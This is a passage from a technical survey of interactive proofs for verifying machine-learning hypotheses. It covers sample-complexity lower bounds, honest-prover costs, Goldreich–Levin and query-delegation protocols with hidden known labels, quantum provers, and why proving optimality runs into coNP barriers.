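(C·√d − c) / ε²

labeled examples, where C and c are positive constants and δ = 1/3. The bound covers proper and improper protocols. It holds even if the honest prover has unlimited computing power and knows D completely.

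### Coin-flip labels and slightly biased ones

The proof compares two situations that a verifier must tell apart. In both, D picks uniformly among d inputs that H shatters.

In the first situation, a fresh toss of a fair coin decides the label each time an input comes up. Every rule has loss 1/2, so Opt = 1/2. In the second, someone has picked a labeling of the d inputs at random. H shatters the inputs, so some rule h in H produces that labeling, and each label agrees with h(x) with probability 1/2 + 4ε. Now h has loss 1/2 − 4ε, and no rule does better. With ε = 0.05, the hidden rule is right 70% of the time, and Opt is 0.30 instead of 0.50. (The construction needs ε ≤ 1/8, since a probability cannot exceed 1.)

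A cheating prover in the second situation can behave exactly as an honest prover would in the first. It makes up its own examples by picking inputs at random and tossing coins for the labels, then follows the protocol. In the first situation, where the labels are coin tosses, completeness requires the verifier to accept most of the time. In the second, soundness requires the verifier either to reject or to output a hypothesis whose loss is at most 1/2 − 3ε. The prover's messages look the same in both situations, so the verifier can only tell them apart using its own examples.

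Mutreja and Shafer turn this into a reduction. A tester trying to tell the two situations apart can run both sides of the protocol alone, giving the verifier real examples and simulating the prover with coin tosses. If the verifier rejects, the tester concludes that the labels are biased. If the verifier outputs a hypothesis, the tester uses fewer than 3/ε² further examples to check whether its loss is close to 1/2 or clearly below it. This procedure gives the right answer with probability at least 7/12. The verifier therefore needs at least as many examples as the same testing problem requires without a prover, minus the 3/ε² used to check the loss.

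### Why the square root of d appears

As in identity testing, the square root comes from counting pairs of examples that coincide, an effect known as the birthday problem. The first time an input appears, its label tells the verifier nothing, since the hidden rule is random and both labels are equally likely in both situations. Only when an input comes up again can the verifier compare two labels. Under coin tosses, the two agree half the time. Under biased labels, they agree with probability

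(1/2 + 4ε)² + (1/2 − 4ε)² = 1/2 + 32ε²,

which is 58% for ε = 0.05.

With d = 10,000, a sample of 1,000 examples contains about 50 pairs that share an input. The verifier should see about 25 agreements if the labels are coin tosses and 29 if they are biased, but the count typically varies by 3 or 4, so the verifier can't reliably distinguish the two cases. With 2,000 examples there are about 200 pairs, and the expected counts are 100 and 116, with a typical variation of 7. In general, the expected difference grows like ε²m²/d for m examples, while the random variation grows like m/√d. The difference exceeds the variation when m is of order √d/ε².

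This calculation covers only one method, counting agreements. Paninski proved in 2008 that no other method does much better. In the form that Mutreja and Shafer use, his theorem bounds the total variation distance between a sample of m examples from the first situation and one from the second by

½ · √(exp(m²·(8ε)⁴/d) − 1).

A procedure that is right with probability 7/12 needs this distance to be at least 1/6. Solving for m gives m ≥ 0.005·√d/ε², and subtracting the 3/ε² test examples leaves at least (0.005·√d − 3)/ε² for the verifier. An earlier version of the paper has a simpler proof that uses only the birthday problem, but that proof gives √d without the factor 1/ε².

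The explicit bound is negative until d exceeds 360,000, so it gives no information about the class with d = 10,000 in the earlier table. For d = 100 million and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 19,000 examples. Learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so a prover can reduce the verifier's dependence on d from order d to order √d at most. The fooling-distance protocol for unions of intervals achieves this reduction, so no lower bound that grows faster with d can hold for every class.

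The proof uses only the shattered set, so it also applies to classes of infinite VC dimension, which shatter sets of every size. No finite number of examples is enough to verify such a class, just as none is enough to learn it. Knowing the input distribution would not help the verifier in this construction, because it is the same in both situations and only the labels differ.

The proof of the lower bound depends on partly random labels. The bound therefore does not conflict with *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), which gives protocols whose verifier uses fewer than √d examples when the labels are a fixed function of the input and the prover has unlimited computing power.

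### A class for which proper verification saves almost nothing

Some classes don't allow even the quadratic saving, at least if the verifier has to output a member of H. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one on a set of n = 2d² inputs. Their class is a large random collection of balanced functions, which label exactly half of the inputs 1 and the other half 0. The collection is small enough that its VC dimension is of order at most d·log d, because shattering v inputs takes 2^v different functions. A learner therefore needs on the order of d·log d examples for a fixed ε.

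In the hard case, every true label is 1. A balanced rule is wrong on the half of the inputs that it labels 0, so its loss is the probability of that half. This is like a bank that must close half of its branches and has a list of approved plans, where 0 means "close". Each customer uses one branch and wants it to stay open. A plan's loss is the share of customers whose branch closes, and the best plan closes the branches that customers use least. For d = 100, the bank has 20,000 branches.

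If customers are spread evenly over all the branches, every plan has loss 1/2 and is therefore optimal, so completeness requires the verifier to accept one. If the customers instead all use the 10,000 branches that some approved plan f keeps open, f has loss 0. A cheating prover can again act as though customers were spread evenly. In either case, a verifier that samples a few dozen customers will usually find each at a different branch, so it will accept some plan h.

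Many approved plans keep open every branch that appeared in the sample, and the true f could be any of them. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the class so that any two plans have at most 7,500 open branches in common. If h were ε-good for two plans with ε below 1/8, the plans would share more than 7,500. So h is not ε-good for at least one of them, and the verifier cannot determine which. To avoid this, it must draw enough examples for some to repeat, which takes on the order of √n, or d.

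The labels carry no information because they are all the same. The verifier needs to know only how the probability is spread over the inputs, and a prover's description of that is useful only as far as the verifier can check it. The bound holds whatever access to the data the prover has. It is also close to the best possible, because a prover could describe the whole distribution over the 4d² combinations of input and label, and the verifier could check that description with an identity test that uses on the order of d/ε² examples.

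The larger class of all balanced functions on the same 2d² inputs has VC dimension d², so learning it takes on the order of d² examples for a fixed ε. The same identity test verifies it with about d, a quadratic saving. Keeping only a random selection of these functions reduces the number of examples needed for learning to about d·log d, but verification still needs about d, because the remaining functions still divide the inputs in ways that have no simple pattern.

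An improper verifier can avoid the lower bound in this example. The prover proposes the rule "always 1", which has loss 0, and the verifier confirms this with O(log(1/δ)/ε²) examples. For the bank, that rule would mean closing no branches, so it is useful only to someone who wants predictions and does not care what form the rule takes. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the same approach works whenever the labels are a function of the input, provided that the prover can find the function and describe it briefly and the verifier can evaluate it. They leave open the case of noisy labels, where there may be no rule with loss near zero to propose. Mutreja and Shafer's bound does apply to improper protocols with noisy labels, but it grows only as √d.

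### When the honest prover can assume an input distribution

A worst-case bound may be too pessimistic for someone who expects a particular input distribution. Bun and colleagues prove a lower bound for testable verification, in which only the completeness guarantee assumes that inputs come from a known distribution, D_X. Their bound uses Rademacher complexity instead of the VC dimension. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise on inputs drawn from D_X.

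To define it, draw m inputs x₁, …, x_m from D_X and give each one a random sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Write f±(x) for the prediction of a rule f, recoded as +1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0. Then

R_m(H, D_X) = E[ sup over f in H of | (1/m) · Σ σ_i · f±(x_i) | ],

where the average is over both the inputs and the signs. If H shatters the inputs in a typical sample of size m and those inputs are all different, R_m is about 1, since some rule matches every sign. If H contains only the two constant rules, R_m is about 0.8/√m, or 0.008 for 10,000 inputs. For a class of VC dimension d, R_m is at most of order √(d/m), and it can be much smaller for a particular D_X. For example, a union of 10,000 intervals can fit arbitrary labels on 20,000 different protein levels. But if a clinic's instrument reports only 50 possible levels, a rule can do no more than choose one answer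 for each level, and R_m falls off much sooner as m grows.

Bun and colleagues' theorem applies when m is at least a constant times 1/ε⁴ and R_m(H, D_X) > 4ε. If δ is a small enough constant, every testable protocol for H then needs on the order of √m examples. The best bound comes from the largest m at which the class still fits noise this well.

This square root also comes from the birthday problem. Suppose someone draws m inputs from D_X, labels each with a coin toss, and makes the resulting list the entire population, so that every example is a random draw from the list. If H contains the opposite of each of its rules, as Bun and colleagues assume, then because R_m is large, some rule in H usually beats chance on the list by more than ε. But a verifier that draws far fewer than √m examples is unlikely to see any entry twice, so its sample looks exactly like fresh inputs with coin-toss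 labels. For such data, an honest prover would correctly claim that nothing beats a loss of 1/2, and the verifier would have to accept. The same obstacle underlies Bun and colleagues' proof, which goes through testers for fooling distance and uses a random half of such a list.

Inputs from the list take at most m values, so they do not follow D_X. The argument therefore works only if soundness also holds for input distributions other than D_X, so the bound does not apply to distribution-specific verification.

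If D_X is uniform on a shattered set of size d, the class fits noise to within 4ε until m reaches about d/ε². The new bound is then of order √d/ε, which is weaker than Mutreja and Shafer's by a factor of 1/ε, but it also applies to other input distributions. For an upper bound, a learner that checks its own distributional assumption needs no prover and uses roughly m examples, where m is now the sample size at which R_m drops to order ε. That leaves a quadratic gap, as in the distribution-free case.

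### How few examples an honest prover can use

In PAC verification, the honest prover needs many examples. It and the verifier together find an ε-good hypothesis for any D, so together they are a learner and need on the order of d/ε² examples. If the verifier uses only √d/ε², the prover must draw the rest. It is less clear whether proving a model good takes much more data than finding it. The honest prover in Mutreja and Shafer's protocol for intervals uses d²/ε⁴ examples.

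Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, answer a similar question about properties of distributions. One example is being uniform over some unknown subset of N possible outcomes. A tester without a prover needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples to check this property. In a protocol from 2023, the verifier needs only about √N samples, but the honest prover draws about N. Herman and Rothblum prove that in any protocol, either the verifier needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples, as many as the tester needs alone, or the honest prover needs on the order of N.

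If N is a million and we ignore constants, an analyst needs about 10,000 samples to find out whether the property holds. To convince a verifier who can draw only 1,000 samples, the same analyst needs about a million, which is enough to learn the entire distribution.

The proof begins by simplifying the protocol. However many rounds it has, an honest prover could send all its samples at the start and let the verifier work out every later reply. This makes the message longer and gives the verifier more computing to do, but neither party needs extra samples. The prover's whole contribution is then a list of samples, and a tester can forge such a list if it is short enough:

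1. The tester mixes the unknown distribution, half and half, with one of its own that is uniform on a set of outcomes it has chosen. If the unknown distribution is uniform on a set of the same size, the mixture is uniform on the two sets together.
2. It writes the prover's list using only outcomes from its own set, with the right pattern of repeats. The list fits if it contains no more different outcomes than the set does, which is where the threshold of order N comes from.
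3. It scrambles the names of all the outcomes, so that the verifier can't tell which came from which half.

If the property holds, the forged list looks exactly like an honest one. If the unknown distribution is far from having the property, soundness makes the verifier reject, whatever list it receives. The tester uses samples from the unknown distribution only to play the verifier, so the verifier needs as many samples as a tester does. The argument also covers protocols whose soundness relies on cryptographic assumptions.

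Herman and Rothblum prove the same kind of result for bounds on the probability that k independent draws all give the same outcome, where a tester needs on the order of N^(1−1/k) samples. They also treat a distribution's distance from uniform and the number of outcomes that can occur, two properties for which a tester needs on the order of N/log N samples. If the verifier's number of samples for either property grows no faster than N^(1−c) for some constant c > 0, the honest prover needs on the order of N, more than the tester. Their theorem does not rule out a protocol in which both parties use slightly fewer than N samples.

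*On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) presents exceptions, which are properties for which the verifier needs fewer samples than a tester and the honest prover needs fewer than a learner. Goldreich, commenting on the paper by Herman and Rothblum, calls these properties unnatural. Couteau and colleagues respond to the negative result by giving the parties other kinds of access to the data, such as control over the random numbers a data generator uses.

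These theorems leave open whether the prover for intervals could manage with d/ε² examples instead of d²/ε⁴, but they show that, for related problems, proving a fact about a distribution can take far more data than knowing it. A seller who collects just enough data to train a good model may need more to convince a buyer that it is good.

### Which classes allow the full saving

In distribution-free verification, the number of examples needed lies between about √d/ε² and d/ε². Unions of intervals are at the lower end, and the random balanced functions are close to the upper end if verification has to be proper. For unions of k disjoint rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions, the protocol of Bun and colleagues uses about k^(6/7) examples, but the true exponent could be as low as 1/2.

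The VC dimension alone doesn't determine how many examples a verifier needs. A class of balanced functions and a class of unions of intervals can have similar VC dimensions but need very different numbers of examples. This suggests that what matters more is how many separate regions the verifier has to check the probabilities of. For unions of d intervals, about d/ε regions are enough whatever the distribution, but the balanced functions cut across all 2d² inputs. Fooling distance doesn't remove this difficulty. Bun and colleagues use the 2020 lower bound to show that, for some classes of VC dimension close to d, a tester that works for every described distribution needs on the order of d examples.

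They list an exact characterization for testers of this kind as an open problem and explain why a simple formula is unlikely. If the class contains every function, the task becomes ordinary identity testing, and the known formulas for that already depend on the described distribution in a complicated way. Any general answer would have to include those formulas as a special case.

For a class with d = 1 billion and ε = 0.05, the explicit lower bound is about 62,000 examples, while learning takes on the order of 400 billion. Without a protocol like the one for intervals, or a lower bound like the one for balanced functions, a buyer knows only that the number of examples needed for verification is between those two figures.

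## Checking with random examples what was learned by asking questions

In the protocols so far, both parties draw random examples, and the verifier needs fewer. A prover can also have a better kind of data. For example, a drug company can make any compound it likes and test whether it works, while a regulator may see results only for a random selection. In learning theory terms, the company can make membership queries and the regulator can't. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether some rules that are hard to learn from random examples alone can still be verified that way. They found a class of such rules, assuming that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard.

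### Learning parity with noise

The inputs are strings of n bits, such as the answers to n yes-or-no questions about a compound. A parity is a rule that outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in a fixed set S of positions, and 0 otherwise. With S = {1, 3}, it outputs 1 for 110 and 0 for 101. There are 2^n parities, one for each set of positions.

If the labels follow a parity exactly, a learner needs only slightly more than n random examples. Each example gives a linear equation about which positions belong to S, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, finds S quickly. But if each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, this method can fail, because elimination combines many equations and a single wrong label can make the answer wrong. The learner could keep drawing batches of n examples until every label in a batch is right. This takes about 38,000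 attempts for n = 100 and nearly 10⁴⁶ for n = 1,000.

The difficulty is computational. Parities have VC dimension n, so on the order of n/ε² examples are enough to identify a near-optimal one. But the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, which some cryptography also relies on, is that no efficient algorithm can find it among the 2^n candidates.

Membership queries make the problem much easier. To test whether position i is in S, a learner can ask for the labels of some input x and of x with bit i flipped. Without noise, the two labels differ exactly when i is in S. When 10% of labels are wrong, at most 20% of these comparisons are wrong, so a majority vote over a few dozen random choices of x usually gives the right answer for each position.

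For this comparison to make sense, an input must have the same label each time someone asks for it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed function f determines the labels and that any noise in an input's label is also fixed. A learner with random examples can't exploit this because it will practically never see the same input twice among the 2^n possible inputs, so fixed noise looks the same to it as noise drawn anew for each example.

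### Fourier coefficients

One number, the Fourier coefficient, measures how well f matches a given parity. Write χ_S for the parity on S. For uniformly random inputs x,

f̂(S) = Pr[f(x) = χ_S(x)] − Pr[f(x) ≠ χ_S(x)] = 1 − 2·L_D(χ_S).

A parity with a coefficient of 1 equals f, and one with a coefficient of 0 predicts f no better than a coin toss. The best parity has the largest coefficient, so to show that no parity is much better than the proposed one, a prover must show that no coefficient is much larger than that parity's.

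If we write +1 for the label 0 and −1 for the label 1, every function is a weighted sum of parities, with its Fourier coefficients as the weights. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is half the sum of the three single-bit parities, minus half the parity of all three bits. Its four nonzero coefficients each have size 1/2, so their squares add up to 1. By Parseval's identity, the squares add up to 1 for every function with two labels. At most 1/τ² of the 2^n coefficients can therefore have size τ or more, so no more than 100 can have size 0.1 or more, however large n is.

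A function is t-sparse if at most t of its coefficients are nonzero. Small decision trees are sparse, since a tree that tests at most k bits of any input has at most 4^k nonzero coefficients. The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues uses the t-sparse functions as its class H. These functions may output any real number, so the loss is the average squared error. Under this loss, the best t-sparse approximation to f keeps the t largest coefficients of f and sets the rest to zero.

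A verifier that knew which coefficients were large could learn f by itself. Estimating one coefficient to within λ takes 2·ln(2/δ)/λ² random examples, or about 3,000 for λ = δ = 0.05. But the verifier can't go through all 2^n sets to find the large coefficients. A prover could send a list of them. Small coefficients on the list would do no harm, because the verifier would estimate them and find that they were small, but a dishonest prover could do harm by leaving out a large one.

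### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by having the verifier ask for labels and work out the list itself. They adapt Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm, which uses membership queries to find every coefficient of size at least τ. In the interactive version, the prover answers the queries. Each round has five steps, where adding two inputs means adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0.

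1. V draws m random examples x₁, …, x_m, where m is about log₂(40n/τ⁴). It also picks a position i* at random and keeps it secret.
2. V flips bit i* in each of its examples and takes the set H of all sums of the results, which normally has 2^m members. It describes H to P by sending a random basis, that is, m inputs whose sums make up H.
3. P takes every member of H, flips each of its n bits in turn, and sends back the labels of all the resulting inputs.
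4. V looks for its own examples among them. They are all there, because flipping bit i* a second time restores the original input. If P has given any of them the wrong label, V rejects.
5. V guesses which labels the parity it is looking for gives to the m basis inputs, and works out from these its labels on the rest of H. For each position i, it then compares the parity's label for each nonzero member x of H with P's label for x with bit i flipped. If most of these pairs differ, V puts i in the candidate set. It does this for all 2^m possible guesses.

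The guessing in step 5 lets the method cope with heavy noise. Comparing two noisy labels works when 10% of them are wrong, but can fail when 40% are. If V guesses correctly, the parity's labels on H contain no noise, so each comparison involves only one noisy label. The votes will then identify any parity that agrees with f noticeably more than half the time. If f mostly disagrees with the parity, the parity's coefficient is large but negative and every vote gives the wrong answer, so V also adds the complement of each candidate set to its list.

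Here is a round with n = 3. Let f be the parity on {1, 3}, except that f(111) = 1 where the parity gives 0. The parity differs from f on one of the eight inputs, so its coefficient is 0.75. The other seven coefficients are each 0.25 or −0.25.

V draws 110 and 011, both with label 1, and secretly picks i* = 2. Flipping bit 2 turns them into 100 and 001, so H = {000, 100, 001, 101}. V sends the basis 101 and 001. The requested labels cover all eight inputs, including the two that V already knows. When V correctly guesses that the parity labels 101 as 0 and 001 as 1, it can infer that their sum, 100, has label 1. The comparisons are as follows.

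| Member of H | Parity's label | P's label, bit 1 flipped | P's label, bit 2 flipped | P's label, bit 3 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | f(001) = 1 | f(111) = 1 | f(100) = 1 |
| 001 | 1 | f(101) = 0 | f(011) = 1 | f(000) = 0 |
| 100 | 1 | f(000) = 0 | f(110) = 1 | f(101) = 0 |
| Pairs that differ | | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The majority votes include positions 1 and 3 and exclude position 2, which gives the right set, {1, 3}. The one wrong vote comes from the noisy label of 111. The other guesses and the complements add {2}, {1, 2, 3} and the empty set to the list, but V's own data will show that their coefficients are small.

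### The chance of catching a cheat

A prover who wants to hide {1, 3} could claim that 011 and 110 both have label 0. All three votes for position 2 would then be in favor, and {1, 3} would disappear from the list, whichever guess V made. In the round above, V knows both labels and rejects. The prover can't foresee this, because H looks the same whichever position V picked. V picks position 2 with probability 1/3, and its two examples are then among 110, 011 and 111. The prover lied about two of these three inputs, so V's examples include at least one of the lies, and the chance of catching the prover is 1/3.

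V repeats the procedure with new examples and keeps the candidates from every round. One honest round could be enough to reveal {1, 3}, so the prover has to lie in every round. If it has a 2/3 chance of escaping detection in each round, it would escape detection in all 12 rounds with probability (2/3)¹², which is less than 1%.

With more positions, a prover can lie less often about each one. If it lies about no more than a τ/4 fraction of the labels for each position, the votes are still usually correct. If it lies about more than that for some position, V picks that position with probability 1/n, and then each of its examples has at least a τ/4 chance of exposing a lie. V therefore catches the prover with probability at least τ/(4n) per round and needs about (4n/τ)·log(1/δ) rounds. The parties can run all the rounds at once, so they exchange only two messages.

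For n = 100, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the chance per round is at least 1 in 4,000. V runs about 17,000 rounds with 26 examples each, or about 450,000 in total. The honest prover must supply about 10¹⁴ labels, a number that grows polynomially in n and 1/τ but is hardly practical. The estimate is cautious because the proof counts only one of V's 26 examples in each round.

V then estimates the coefficients on its list from further random examples and outputs the sum of the corresponding parities, weighted by these estimates. To compete with the best t-sparse function, it sets τ = ε/(4t). The protocol is improper because the output usually has more than t terms. V's running time and the number of examples it uses are polynomial in n, t, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Under the LPN assumption, no efficient algorithm could do the same from random examples alone.

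### Query delegation

Hiding known answers among the questions also works for much simpler tasks. Suppose that a hospital has millions of scans but few diagnoses, because each diagnosis takes a radiologist's time. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for this situation, which they call query delegation:

1. V takes k = 4·ln(2/δ)/ε labeled examples and adds enough unlabeled inputs to make a training set of the usual size, on the order of d/ε².
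2. V shuffles them and sends them all to P without labels.
3. P labels them.
4. V checks the k labels that it already knows and rejects if P got any of them wrong. Otherwise, it trains on the whole set by choosing the rule in H that makes the fewest mistakes.

If P mislabels more than an ε/4 fraction of the inputs, the chance that V knows none of the correct labels for those inputs is at most e^(−εk/4), which is δ/2. If P mislabels no more than that, each rule's loss on the training set changes by at most ε/4, and the rule that V chooses is still ε-good. With ε = δ = 0.05, V needs about 300 labels of its own, whatever the VC dimension d. Learning takes on the order of 4 million labels when d = 10,000.

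No protocol could use far fewer labels. *Refereed Learning* (2025) shows that even a verifier with two competing provers, one of them honest, can need on the order of 1/η labeled examples, where η is the excess loss it allows. The proof uses two rules that differ on a single rare input. The dishonest prover behaves exactly as an honest one would if the other rule were true, so the verifier can't tell which prover to believe until it draws that input. A verifier with only one prover faces the same problem.

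Query delegation requires every input to have one correct label. If the provider's radiologists and the hospital's disagree about 1% of scans, an honest provider will match all 300 known labels only about 5% of the time. V also has to do the training itself, so the protocol is efficient only if there is an efficient algorithm for choosing the best rule. This excludes parities with noise, because V would have plenty of labeled data but no efficient way to find the best parity. The Goldreich–Levin protocol avoids this problem by choosing questions whose answers make the computation easy.

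Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version without interaction. If everyone has access to the same public list of random inputs, P can publish its labels for the list once. Anyone who can make membership queries can later check on the order of log(1/δ)/ε of those labels.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses spot checks to save computation instead of labels. Data attribution measures how much each training example contributes to a model's behavior. Estimating the error of an attribution takes on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations. If P does these and V repeats a small random subset, V performs only about 1/ε² evaluations.

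### Using fewer than n examples

In the Goldreich–Levin protocol, the number of examples that V needs grows with n. Gur and colleagues remove this dependence in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*. Their verifier finds the t largest coefficients, up to an error of ε, from a number of random examples polynomial in t/ε. A learner couldn't do this alone, because there are 2^n parities and each label gives at most one bit of information, so identifying the right one takes about n examples even without noise. In the new protocol, V gets those n bits from the prover and uses its examples only to check them.

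V finds how large the biggest coefficients are without finding which sets they belong to. It picks s random sets of positions and sorts the 2^n parities into 2^s groups, according to whether each parity's set S shares an odd or even number of positions with each random set. Two different parities land in the same group with probability 2^(−s). Since few coefficients are large, a modest s is enough to make it likely that no group contains more than one of them.

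V then estimates the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in each group. The fourth root of this sum is close to the largest coefficient in the group. Suppose a group contains one coefficient of 0.3 and 5,000 coefficients of 0.01. The square root of the sum of squares is 0.77, from which V can infer little about the largest coefficient. The fourth root of the sum of fourth powers is 0.3005.

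To estimate the fourth powers, V needs the labels of random inputs x, y and z, and of x + y + z + w, where w is a random sum of the s strings that mark the chosen sets of positions. The labels are written as +1 or −1. For each group, V can multiply the four labels together, then multiply the result by a sign computed from w and the group. The average of this product equals the sum of the fourth powers in the group.

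The prover must name the sets with the t largest coefficients. V estimates these coefficients from its own examples. If a group that contains none of the named sets has a clearly larger coefficient than the smallest among the named sets, the prover has left out a set it should have named, and V rejects.

This check needs membership queries, because V can't wait for x + y + z + w to turn up in a random sample. Gur and colleagues have the prover answer them, and give a general method for detecting false answers. V puts one random example, whose label it knows, in a random position among its q queries and generates the others to fit. With x, y, z and x + y + z + w, for instance, V can fix any one of the four and still choose the rest. Each query on its own is uniformly distributed, as a random example is, so the prover can't tell which label V already knows.

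A prover who lies about one answer goes undetected in a single run with probability 1 − 1/q. V therefore repeats the procedure on the order of q·log(1/δ) times, using one new example each time, and takes the majority result. This method works for any protocol in which V fixes its queries in advance, each query looks like a random example, and V can build the rest of the queries around a given one.

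### Juntas and shallow circuits

Gur and colleagues apply the recipe to k-juntas, which are functions that depend on only k of the n input bits. For example, a disease might depend on only 5 of 20,000 genes. De, Mossel and Neeman published an algorithm in 2019 that can estimate Opt for this class by making queries. V uses this algorithm to compare Opt with the loss of the prover's hypothesis, and the recipe replaces the queries with random examples. V needs 2^k·poly(k/ε) random examples, where poly is some polynomial, and this number again doesn't depend on n.

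This saves only a little data. A learner without a prover can learn from about k·2^k·log n/ε² random examples. For 20,000 genes, log n is only about 10, so the unspecified polynomial in V's bound could easily cancel out the saving. V saves much more computation. There are about 3·10¹⁹ ways to choose 5 genes out of 20,000, and V doesn't have to search through them. For fixed k, ε and δ, its running time is polynomial in n, with an exponent that doesn't grow with k. The bound on the honest prover's running time is polynomial in n^k, so the prover is efficient only when k is very small.

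Gur and colleagues' result for AC⁰[2] covers much more complicated rules, namely circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, where each gate computes the AND, OR, NOT or parity of any number of inputs. In 2024, nobody knew how to learn this class efficiently from random examples, even when some circuit fits the data perfectly. An efficient agnostic learner that uses random examples would also solve LPN in quasi-polynomial time, meaning time of the form 2^(polylog n), where polylog n is some power of log n.

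With a prover, V can verify using quasi-polynomially many random examples, and both parties run in quasi-polynomial time. The protocol builds on a 2017 algorithm that learns such circuits by querying the labels of whole blocks of related inputs. V hides an example with a known label in one of the blocks. The algorithm also needs a rough estimate of Opt, which V doesn't have, so V runs it with a series of guesses and tests the resulting hypotheses on its own data.

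The target is α·Opt instead of Opt, where α is of order log^(16d+8) n for circuits with d layers (d is not the VC dimension here). Opt also has to be above n^(−(log n)/2), although a version of the protocol that uses more resources lowers this limit. The bounds are useful only for enormous n. With d = 2 and n = 1,000, and leaving out constants, α is about 10⁴⁰, so the guarantee is meaningful only if a circuit in the class fits the data almost perfectly. The bound on the number of examples is exponential in log¹⁰ n, which is about 10¹⁰, so it far exceeds the 2^1000 possible inputs. The theorem shows that a prover can make up for the lack of membership queries even for a class that nobody could learn without them.

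### Quantum provers

A quantum computer can find large Fourier coefficients without making membership queries. Instead of random examples, it uses copies of a quantum state that is a superposition of all the pairs (x, f(x)). A simple operation on one copy succeeds half the time, and when it succeeds, it outputs a set S with probability f̂(S)². For the three-bit function above, a successful operation outputs {1, 3} with probability 9/16 and each of the other seven sets with probability 1/16.

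In *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning*, Caro, Hinsche and colleagues (2023) ask how someone with an ordinary computer and ordinary random examples could check the results of quantum learning. They expect that only a few organizations will have quantum computers and quantum data, and that everyone else will have to use them remotely.

Their check is simpler than the Goldreich–Levin protocol and takes a single exchange. P sends a list of all the sets with nonzero coefficients. V estimates these coefficients from its own examples and adds up their squares. By Parseval's identity, the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so if the total for the list is close to 1, P can't have left out a large one. For example, if P claimed that the majority vote of three bits had only three nonzero coefficients, their squares would add up to 3/4 and V would reject. V accepts if its total is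 at least 1 − ε²/8. Any coefficient missing from the list then has size at most ε/2, even allowing for errors in V's estimates, so V can safely output the best parity on the list.

The check works only if the list is short. Caro and colleagues therefore assume that every nonzero coefficient of f has size at least some ϑ, so there are at most 1/ϑ² of them. V needs on the order of log(1/(δϑ²))/(ε⁴ϑ⁴) examples, again regardless of n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ε = 0.1 this is 160,000 examples for ϑ = 0.5 and 100 million for ϑ = 0.1.

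When the labels are noisy, meaning that the same input can have different labels, the squares add up to less than 1. Caro and colleagues then assume that V knows the total approximately in advance. This is a strong assumption, though the total doesn't determine Opt. A total of 0.36, for example, could come from one coefficient of 0.6 or from four coefficients of 0.3. The best parity would have loss 0.20 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. The honest prover also needs a new kind of quantum data, in which each copy of the state has its own random set of labels. Nobody has shown how to use the usual kind of quantum example when labels are noisy.

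Under these assumptions, learning the best parity from random examples is still as hard as LPN. If V can make only statistical queries, which return the average of a function over D to within a tolerance, Caro and colleagues' result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Earlier work showed that a learner restricted to such queries can't find parities efficiently, whereas V needs only about 1/ϑ² queries.

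Caro and colleagues prove that distribution-free learning requires as many of their quantum examples as ordinary ones, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound of order √d on the verifier's examples also holds when the prover is quantum. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) extends this work to problems in which the object to be learned is a quantum state, and to verifiers with limited quantum memory.

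### Uniform inputs and membership queries

All the protocols in this section except query delegation assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed, meaning that every string of n bits is equally likely. Real data are rarely uniform. In patient records, for example, age, weight and blood pressure are related, and many combinations of values never occur.

Without uniform inputs, V can't hide which labels it knows. Flipping one bit of a real patient's record may produce an impossible one, such as a man recorded as pregnant. A dishonest prover could then correctly label the records that look real and lie about the rest. The identity behind the quantum protocol's check also doesn't hold in general when inputs aren't uniform. These protocols are what Bun and colleagues call distribution-specific, so even their soundness depends on uniform inputs. V can't practically confirm that its inputs are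 uniform, since the test would take about 10¹⁵ samples for n = 100. Query delegation, by contrast, works for any input distribution from which V can draw unlabeled inputs.

The honest prover must also be able to find the label of any input that V asks about. This is realistic when the labels come from a program, a simulation or a laboratory test, but not when they come from records of past events, which contain no outcomes for hypothetical patients. A prover with only random examples couldn't do the job either, because under the LPN assumption it couldn't find the best parity itself. Query delegation again requires less of P, which has to label only inputs that V has drawn from the real distribution. A company that employs enough radiologists could do that.

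## Running time and provers with unlimited power

A learner can have enough data but not enough time to use it, as parities with noise show. To look at computation by itself, suppose the verifier and the prover share a labeled sample S, large enough that every rule in H has nearly the same loss on S as under D. Neither party needs more data, so the only question is how long the verifier takes to decide whether a hypothesis h is close to the best rule in H on S.

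### Low loss and lowest loss

A conjunction over 100 symptoms can require each symptom to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions, or about 5·10⁴⁷. Suppose a seller offers a conjunction h and claims that it makes 150 mistakes on a sample of 1,000 patients and that no conjunction makes fewer. The buyer can check the first claim by running h on the 1,000 patients. The second claim is about every conjunction, and nobody can test 5·10⁴⁷ of them one by one.

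If the rules in H have short descriptions and are quick to evaluate, then deciding whether some rule in H makes fewer than 150 mistakes on S is in NP, because a rule that does so can be checked quickly. To prove optimality, the seller has to show that no such rule exists, which is a coNP statement.

For many classes, short proofs of optimality probably don't exist. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) explains that researchers usually prove proper learning hard by showing that it is NP-hard to tell whether any rule in H fits a sample perfectly. If every sample had a short proof of which rule is best, those proofs would also show when no rule fits a sample, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe the two differ. Unions of intervals don't have this problem because dynamic programming finds the best union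 quickly, so a buyer who has the sample can repeat the calculation.

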